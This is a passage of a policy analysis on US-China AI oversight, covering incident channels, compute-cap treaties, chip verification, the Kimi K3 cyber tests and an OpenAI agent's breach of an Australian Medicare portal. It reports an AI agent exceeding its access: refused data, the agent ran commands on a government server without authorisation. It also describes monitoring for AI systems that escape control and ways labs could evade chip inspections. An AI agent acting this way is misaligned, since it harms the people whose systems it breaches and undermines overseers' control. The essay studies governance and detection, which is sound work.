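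An AI developer could also receive conflicting instructions from two governments. The EU's AI Office can demand documents about how DeepSeek trained a model. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If Chinese officials decided that the AI Office was such a body and refused approval, DeepSeek could obey only one government. There is no agreed rule for which one it should obey, and the two governments would probably disagree.

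Peer governments can also leave gaps in oversight, because each assumes that another is responsible for a problem. For example, a Chinese company might train a model in a Malaysian data centre. The United States may count the chips under its export rules, while China's binding rules mainly cover services offered to the Chinese public. None of the three governments is clearly responsible for checking whether the company trains and tests the model safely.

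Warnings can come too late even when somebody has seen the danger. German air traffic controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft roughly two minutes before the collision and repeatedly telephoned Zurich but could not get through. With AI, the delay might come from lawyers or diplomats. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory and doubles the number of computers it has infected every six hours. If officials take two days to agree on the wording of a warning, the agent will have infected 256 times as many computers by the time the other country receives it.

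The fix after the Überlingen collision was a rule stating in advance which instructions pilots should follow. The United States and China could write similar rules for AI, such as one deciding which government leads the response when a model from one country causes damage in the other. They would have to agree on these rules between themselves, because neither would accept the other's instructions and AI has no equivalent of ICAO to propose them.

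### How one regulator checks another

Aviation also has a model that falls between a world authority and loose coordination. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other countries' regulators meet the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards when they oversee airlines that fly to the United States. The FAA examines each regulator's laws, staff and inspections, and whether the regulator makes airlines fix the problems it finds. The FAA does not judge every foreign airline itself.

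A country that meets the standards receives a Category 1 rating. If it falls to Category 2, its airlines can usually keep their existing American flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. The ban on new routes during that period gave Mexican airlines a reason to want a better regulator at home.

The FAA meets all four conditions for control without authority over Mexico. Its goal is safe flights to the United States, it can act by limiting access to American airports, ICAO's standards give it a model of good oversight, and its visits let it observe. A country may refuse an assessment if it is willing to give up the flights.

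A similar scheme for AI would need several things that did not exist in late 2026:

| What the aviation scheme relies on | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| International standards for regulators | National rules and safety frameworks | Common minimum standards for testing, security and incident reports |
| A competent regulator in each country | CAISI, the EU's AI Office, China's CAC | A clear legal duty in each country to oversee catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
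| Visits to the foreign regulator | Meetings and published reports | Permission to see how the regulator checks its laboratories |
| Access that a country can restrict | App stores, cloud services and government contracts | A way to restrict open weights after release |

The aviation method would work better for DeepSeek's hosted app, or for American cloud companies that sell access to its models, than for private copies. It relies on airlines needing permission for each landing, and anyone can run a downloaded model without permission. Access to chips would be a stronger incentive, because the laboratory needs it before training begins.

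The scheme would also bind the United States. CAISI tests models but does not license them, and a Chinese assessor could reasonably ask which American official has the power to stop an unsafe release. If Washington refused to answer while restricting Chinese companies for the same failing, Beijing would have good reason to see the assessment as a trade weapon. ICAO reduces this suspicion by auditing regulators in all its member countries against the same standards.

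### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the US and Chinese presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, US and Chinese economic officials met in New York. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the American work, so the same officials were negotiating over both AI safety and tariffs.

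The governments published separate accounts of the September summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
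| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The US and Chinese accounts differ only in what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

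Neither government publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent later said that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

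Governments have already agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union did not promptly warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. That September, states adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a state to report nuclear accidents that may release radiation across a border and affect another country's safety. The report must include the time, place, likely cause and expected spread. An AI version could require a warning whenever a model escapes its developer's control and reaches computers in another country.

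A channel also works only if both governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials might be even less willing to report that one of their own laboratories had lost control of an AI agent, especially if the other country could use the report to justify new chip controls.

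### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He described the dialogue as a way to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' account of the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

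Testing before release matters most for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, because nobody can recall them afterwards. But sharing testing methods would not by itself give CAISI access to unreleased models or their test results, and testers may keep their best methods private.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account reports no statement about AI from Trump and doesn't mention testing methods, the incident channel or any limit on military AI. The US government had not published an account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in The Straits Times.

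Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xi may well have accepted the idea in the meeting, but Bessent's remarks are the only public evidence of the wording.

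Bessent also described the commitment in two ways, first saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first wording could cover the choice of a single target, while the second might allow an autonomous weapon to choose many targets once a general had approved the operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that clear limits were necessary because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

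An earlier agreement was narrower and easier to document. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The commitment was specific, but it provided no way to check compliance. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the 2026 pledge would work.

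The table gives one interpretation of where each step belongs in a global control structure:

| Step | Place in the control structure | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Communication between peers, and feedback if they share facts about their laboratories | Regular participants and a list of facts to share |
| Incident channel | Feedback, once someone uses it | A definition of an incident, staff and rules for responding |
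| Exchange of testing methods | A better model of the process, and feedback if results are included | Shared tests and access before release |
| Human control of AI, including military AI | Statement of a goal | An agreed text, a definition and a means of checking |

None of the four is a control action, because none requires either government to delay a model, inspect a laboratory or stop an unsafe training run. The chip rule that the United States issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting was a control action, but a unilateral one.

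Communication still has some value. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September working groups could stop disputes from escalating. If an AI agent attacked an American power grid from Chinese servers, a quick message saying that its developer had lost control of it could prevent a military response. Whether American officials believed the message would depend partly on what they could check.

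### A draft treaty

A binding agreement would need control actions and a way to verify them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods.

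The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI. The main thresholds are:

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² calculations | Allowed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ calculations | Banned |
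| Owning a group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

The limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's V3 in 2024 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, more than three times the cap. The computing threshold in China's draft export rule is a hundred times the cap. Companies could keep offering existing models but could not train the next generation.

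The limit on chips outside monitored facilities makes large secret training runs slow. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 16 of them could reach the cap of 10²⁴ in about

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or five years. They could pass the lower threshold of 10²² in about 18 days, so an unmonitored group could still carry out a training run that should have been registered.

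Members would report where their chips are, and the coalition's technical body would track new chips from the factory and check how data centres use them. It could also inspect suspicious sites, while intelligence agencies would look for undeclared facilities. The body would mostly observe, because the United States, China and other members would keep the power to enforce the agreement. The arrangement would resemble the IAEA, except that the leading states would also accept limits on themselves.

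Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it is an imperfect substitute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. If that rate continued, after roughly 14 months a laboratory could reproduce V3's ability while staying within the cap. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train or compliance harder to verify.

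Restrictions on AI research are harder to enforce than limits on chips. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but researchers can develop a better training method on a few computers and describe it in an email. Governments would have to monitor scientists through interviews, tips from colleagues and perhaps surveillance. Even if governments agreed that the danger justified this, officials could abuse these powers to suppress unrelated research or help a favoured company.

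Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement. The agreement would also have to deal with countries that did not join and with models already in circulation, including DeepSeek's.

### Checking what chips are doing

A less demanding agreement could require laboratories to test powerful models before releasing them widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. It examines how states could check large-scale AI work without learning each other's commercial or military secrets, and covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

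They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, attached to the chips, that could record data moving between chips or physical signals such as electricity use. The other three depend on people, including staff who report violations or answer inspectors' questions.

In one form of monitoring, a laboratory declares what its chips did on a given day. A device outside the chips keeps a tamper-resistant record of their data traffic. Inspectors choose some periods at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work declared for those periods. If the results do not match the record, the laboratory has made an error or a false declaration. The inspectors learn whether the results match without receiving the model's weights.

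They don't need to repeat everything. If a fraction f of the recorded work is false and inspectors check n random samples, the chance that they find at least one false sample is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the work is false, checking 300 samples gives a 95% chance of finding some of it. This assumes that a mismatch is always visible and that the laboratory cannot predict which samples the inspectors will choose.

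Undeclared chips are harder to monitor because the data centres housing them would have no monitoring devices. Inspectors would instead need records from chip factories, satellite images of suspicious buildings and information from staff. A laboratory might also divide one project among several small sites or disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Such a disguise is more plausible than it used to be, because a model generates many answers during reinforcement learning, much as it does when serving customers.

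People who work at a hidden site can help to reveal it. If 500 employees each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 99%. If fear of prison cut each employee's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 39%. A government that cheats deliberately can also choose loyal staff and keep most of them ignorant of the site's purpose, so the lower figure may be closer to what inspectors would face.

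The six methods would make cheating harder because a violator would have to defeat several at once. If each had an independent 40% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have a 95% chance. But a government that controlled the building, staff and chip supply might defeat several methods in the same way, which would lower the chance of detection. Baker and colleagues say that many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against determined attackers. They also want safeguards to stop the system from concentrating power in the hands of whoever runs it.

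Open weights make it easy to verify that a published model is the one inspectors tested. Inspectors can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weights they tested, and anyone who downloads the model can check that its fingerprint matches. DeepSeek, for example, could not pass a test with one model and publish another without somebody noticing. This check would not cover models DeepSeek kept to itself.

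Some monitoring could begin without permission from either government. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI about detecting systems outside human control. It recommends collecting conversations in which users report troubling behaviour, looking for unexpected internet connections or signs that a system has copied itself, and comparing what an AI agent tells its operators with what it does.

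They found that traffic to the companies that run powerful models was the most reliable place to look, because a capable agent normally needs to connect to one of them to work out each step. An agent built on a downloaded model doesn't need that connection if it runs on its operator's own hardware, so the method is weakest against the kind of model that DeepSeek publishes. Many of the most useful records also belong to private companies.

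Bollinger and colleagues propose an international network of monitors independent of AI developers and any single government. Charitable foundations could pay for its first stage. The network would receive feedback but have no power to act, so it would have to persuade governments to respond. Its methods have not been tested on a confirmed case of an AI system escaping human control, because the researchers knew of none.

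### Drawing a controller that does not exist

Sceptics can object that a global model, which places an international body above the American and Chinese governments, describes an arrangement that does not exist. The model may make the two countries' AI laboratories look as controllable as a chemical plant under a national regulator. Officials could then spend years negotiating over the body and neglect defences that their own agencies could build now. Trump's rejection of global regulation makes this a practical concern.

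However, engineers do draw control structures for systems they have not yet built. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA early in a design, when adding missing controls is cheaper. Analysts using STPA consider what happens if a necessary control action is never provided, and an empty place at the top of the diagram is one such case. A national model can't show this gap because the relationship between the two governments lies outside its boundary.

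The comparison with engineering fails in one respect. The client who commissions a chemical plant can order its designers to add a valve, but a world system of AI oversight has no such client. A diagram can identify a useful controller without giving any state a reason to create it. The reply is therefore a convincing defence of the global model as a tool for finding gaps, but much weaker evidence that anyone will fill them.

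An analyst can avoid most of the false reassurance by marking each connection as working, promised or missing. For the United States and China in November 2026, the incident channel would be marked as promised, and inspection of each other's laboratories as missing. Some gaps are much easier to fill than others. The two governments could agree on which incidents require a warning, and who must answer the call, without inspecting any data centres or accepting a higher authority.

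## One open-weight release analysed under each role

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, at first only through its own service, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks, publishing their first results on 23 July. Foreign officials therefore had independent evidence about the model while Moonshot could still have withheld its weights. The planned release also provides a date after which an official response would have come too late.

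### The tests of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. In the first, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, the last being the ability to run any code on the target's computer. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. K3 never reached the final stage, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 weaknesses on average.

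The second test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven of theirs.

K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can complete the simulation, but that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, and attempts can be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that one run of this test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4. On a real network, however, failed attempts might alert someone. The simulation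 had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a path to the end. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a stated malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating such a purpose.

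The joint assessment was preliminary. K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, and the testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what those models can do rather than what the public can use them for. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report and 24% in the joint one, so a difference of a few points may come from the test set-up. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* makes the main finding more secure because it reached much the same result. It found that K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2 but had no verified success on the hardest set of tasks.

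AISI has also estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on individual skills, and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated network. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's V4 was about five months behind on individual skills, so a power company that relied on CAISI's general estimate of eight months could have prepared too slowly.

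Moonshot then published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports. Its licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, although some companies that sell access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but a criminal would have no reason to follow the licence.

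### Four analyses of the release

The table applies STPA to K3, with the United States as the home country. For each role, it lists two unsafe control actions, one that is never taken and one that is taken at the wrong time. Partial control has its own row. All the entries are interpretations.

| Role | Hazard | Controller | Missing action | Mistimed action | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
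| Disturbance | Power companies run systems that an agent built on K3 could break into | Infrastructure regulators | They never order companies to fix known weaknesses | They order repairs only after the weights are public | Set repair deadlines as soon as a closed model shows a dangerous ability |
| Partial control | American chips help to train attack-capable open models that nobody has to test | Commerce Department | It never offers chips in return for safety tests | It makes the offer after the weights are public | License chips on condition that outsiders can test a model before its weights are released |
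| Competitor | American developers offer attack-capable models with weakened safeguards | State regulators | They do not act when a developer skips tests it promised | They accept weaker safeguards before anyone has tested K3 independently | Require minimum tests by law, and independent evidence about a rival before any exception |
| Controlled process | A laboratory in either country publishes attack-capable weights without a safety review | Each laboratory's own government | Beijing does not require cyber tests before a release | Beijing limits such releases only after K3's weights are public | Agree on tests before release and check that the published weights are the ones tested |

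The 11 days between K3's launch and the planned release of its weights were too few for a power company to replace old equipment. Its regulator would have needed to set a deadline earlier, based on what closed models could do. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models followed by the recent gap of four to seven months, they would reach that level between August and November. AISI warns that the past gap does not show whether they will, and K3 had not reached that level by July. But a deadline based on the August date would have done defenders little harm if open models took longer.

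Timing matters differently for the competitor role. When Moonshot announced K3, the model scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. The joint assessment a week later put it well behind the best American models in cyberattacks. An American developer that loosened its cyber safeguards in response to K3 during that week would have overestimated how close K3 was in cyber capability.

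The mistimed action in the last row has partly happened. China proposed export controls on AI in October 2026, eleven weeks after the planned release of K3's weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, above the proposed threshold of 2 trillion, so Moonshot would probably have needed a licence to publish it abroad if the controls had been in force.

STPA also covers actions that could cause a hazard even when they come on time, and chip controls might be one. An analyst interviewed in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says that a shortage of computing power makes open weights more attractive to Chinese laboratories, because other companies can then run the models for users the laboratories can't serve themselves. The analyst does not think the controls fully explain the strategy. But if the controls encourage it even slightly, they add to the supply of models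 that nobody can monitor or recall.

### What each analysis leaves out

Officials who treat K3 as a disturbance will think first about defence and procurement. They can recommend repairs at power companies or a ban on K3 in government offices, but nothing that would change Moonshot's next model, because they take the supply of models as given. They may also undervalue open models as tools for defence. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used open-weight models to fight them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

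If the same officials see Moonshot as a competitor, they will look at how fast American developers move and how strict the rules for them are. This could lead to better tests at OpenAI or Anthropic, or to weaker ones if the officials put winning above everything else. It would not protect a hospital that criminals attack with a downloaded copy of K3, because the harm in this analysis comes from American models.

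Partial control draws attention to chips and other inputs that Moonshot needs. It has nothing to recommend once the weights are public.

An analyst who models Moonshot as a controlled process can recommend agreements and ways to verify them. These could prevent a release that the other measures only prepare for or delay. But they need Beijing's cooperation, and the analyst cannot say which American servers need repair unless the global model also includes the power companies.

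### Whether the choice of model changes policy

A government can act on several roles for foreign developers at once. Between July and November 2026, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, opened an AI dialogue with China and tightened its chip controls. This counts against a strong version of the claim that governments choose policies according to the role they have in mind.

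The record better supports a weaker claim, that each department may think about foreign laboratories in its own way and that the mix of policies may depend on which departments have the most influence. Homeland Security issued the removal order, Commerce wrote the chip rule, and the Treasury led much of the work on the dialogue. But the departments also have different legal powers, and Commerce would probably use export rules whatever role it gave DeepSeek. To show that the role affects policy, a researcher would need to compare officials who have the same powers but see foreign laboratories in different roles.

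*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the picture does matter. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a cycle in which talk of an AI arms race leads governments to deregulate at home and cooperate only weakly abroad, while all professing support for responsible AI. The argument is plausible, but the policies could come before the arms-race talk, as the reaction to R1 suggested.

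A survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) gives some indirect evidence. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. This pattern would fit if people in the two leading AI powers think of AI as a contest between them. It would also fit if people in powerful countries simply trust their own governments to set the rules, or have less to gain from sharing control. The survey did not test whether describing a foreign laboratory differently changed people's preferences.

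Experiments on other subjects suggest that wording can influence opinion, though the effect may be fragile. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people how to reduce crime in an imaginary city. People who read that crime was a beast preying on the city favoured policing and punishment more often than those who read that it was a virus. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed results.

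Results from the general public may not apply to officials. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. A better experiment would recruit officials, give them all the K3 assessment and the same imaginary budget, and show each a randomly chosen control structure. If those who saw K3 as a disturbance spent more on defence than those who saw it as a controlled process, the choice of model would have changed their decision. Without such a result, the claim that models steer policy is reasonable but weakly supported. The K3 table shows which policies an analyst can derive from each role, whether or not governments behave that way.

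### An American agent in an Australian portal

The foreign laboratory in these analyses can be in an allied country as well as a rival one. In June 2026, an AI agent from the US company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of other files and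 created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the non-public material it accessed consisted of aggregate health statistics and file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the agent's behaviour to climbing a fence after being refused entry.

News of the incident took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the problem, which its security team had recorded by 12 August after a review of billions of agent runs. The company took at least 29 more days to report it, emailing a government inbox meant for tip-offs from the public on 10 September. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the government took nine days in all to pass the report upwards. Marles had met OpenAI's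 chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). That question treats OpenAI as a disturbance. The portal was old, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Such repairs work against any intruder, and Australia can make them without OpenAI's help. Banning OpenAI's products from government offices would not have stopped the agent, which came in from outside.

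Australia has no laboratory near the frontier, so the competitor role adds little to the analysis. It still has some reason to keep its rules light, because it competes for AI investment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) notes that Albanese was trying to attract such investment at the time.

Most of Australia's response fits partial control. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes the earlier approach, in which the government relied on existing regulators and an AI Safety Institute monitored AI and advised them. In late 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports plans for a regulator that could punish companies for refusing independent checks of their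 models or failing to report incidents quickly. The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

These plans depend on how the law defines the companies and systems it covers. A rule about products on sale in Australia would not have applied to an internal agent running on OpenAI's computers. To cover such an agent, the law would have to base the duty on what the system does in Australia, wherever its developer runs it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. The federal police gave parliament a narrower explanation, saying they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

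OpenAI seems likely to respond to Australian policy because it has customers in the country and its executives meet Australian ministers. *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they supported mandatory reporting of incidents caused by AI agents. Reporting would burden them much less than a rule that could delay a new model, so their support is limited evidence of how they would react to a stricter law.

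A global model would show the American government as OpenAI's main controller and lead Australia to ask Washington to require developers to warn foreign governments promptly. Australia took a step in this direction in September, when it joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. Such a group can apply pressure, but Australia still depends on American officials to act.

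### Choosing a role

The K3 and Medicare cases suggest four criteria for choosing a role. The first is the hazard, because it shows where the analyst has to look. Unrepaired servers are the responsibility of whoever runs them. An analyst concerned about weakened safeguards at an American company would choose the competitor role, and one concerned about an untested release in Beijing would choose partial control or the global model.

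The second is the **time horizon**. In the week before K3's weights came out, an American power company could treat Moonshot like a storm, something it could prepare for but not prevent. A government planning for models two years away has time to change the supply.

The third criterion is the **levers** the decision-maker holds. Australia can fine OpenAI but has no chips to withhold from Moonshot. The United States can withhold chips from Moonshot, and China can order the company to keep its weights private.

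The last, whether the laboratory **responds to policy**, is the hardest to judge. In October 2026, for example, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the change, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The new model was still better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, and nobody had independently verified the figures.

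The change shows that a laboratory can reduce a dangerous ability before releasing a model's weights, but it does not show that government policy caused the reduction. China had proposed its export controls only a week before the announcement, and Moonshot must have chosen its training data before then. The company may have expected the controls, or it may have been reacting to foreign tests or to its own concerns.

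Applied to particular decision-makers, the criteria give different roles for the same laboratory:

| Decision-maker | Hazard | Time horizon | Main lever | Does the laboratory respond? | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American power company facing K3 | Unrepaired systems | Weeks | Its own repairs | No | Disturbance |
| Californian regulator watching the reaction to K3 | Weakened safeguards at American companies | Months | Penalties for those companies | Not to California | Competitor |
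| US Commerce Department planning for K3's successors | Untested open models | Years | Chips | Possibly | Partial control |
| Australian government facing OpenAI | Intrusions that nobody reports | Months | Fines and access to customers | Probably | Partial control |
| American and Chinese governments together | Untested releases in either country | Years | Authority over their own laboratories | Yes, if its own government acts | Controlled process |

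When two criteria conflict, the analyst can return to the earlier calculation for an outside disturbance, which separates a policy's direct effect at home from its effect through the foreign laboratory. If the effect through the laboratory is close to zero within the period that matters to the decision-maker, treating the laboratory as an outside disturbance is accurate enough. An analyst who cannot estimate that effect should try a small value and a large one. If both lead to the same decision, the uncertainty about the laboratory does not matter.

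### Keeping several models and comparing them

A government doesn't have to choose only one role. It can keep several models, run the same event through each and compare the results. The benefit is largest for policies that look good from one position and bad from another:

| Policy | Defence at home | Race pressure at home | Foreign laboratories | Cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before weights are released | Helps, by showing defenders what to expect | Helps if the rival proves to be far behind, and may hurt if it is close | Helps if the laboratory can still delay the release | Helps if both sides trust the testers |
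| Tighter chip controls | Helps only if defenders use the extra time | Uncertain, since a longer lead may come with more enmity | Slows them, but may encourage open weights | Hurts |
| Mandatory tests for American developers | Little effect on attacks with foreign models | Helps, by limiting how far companies can cut safety | Little direct effect | Helps, by giving Washington something to offer |

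The entries are again an interpretation, but they would be hard to reach using a single model. An official who thought only about Moonshot's computing power could support chip controls without noticing how they might affect open releases or the talks with Beijing. Independent testing rates well in most columns, and the joint assessment of K3 shows that it is possible even without the Chinese government's help. The assessment worked because Moonshot offered K3 as a service before publishing the weights. A longer interval between the two would give testers more time and burden the laboratory less than a ban.

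Each model needs people to maintain it, so a small country might reasonably manage with two, one for defence at home and one for the foreign companies it can influence. Having several models also lets officials pick whichever one supports the policy they already wanted. This would be harder if they wrote down, before an event, which facts would lead them to use each model. For K3, they could have decided before 23 July what they would do if it completed the simulated attack.

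If Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury each keep a separate model, each department may be right about its own part while their policies conflict, and nobody may be responsible for the hardest decisions. Some office has to compare the results and have enough authority to change a department's plans. Merging the models into one large diagram would remove the need for comparison, but the diagram could be too diffuse to use, a problem Carlucci and colleagues avoided by studying a single company.
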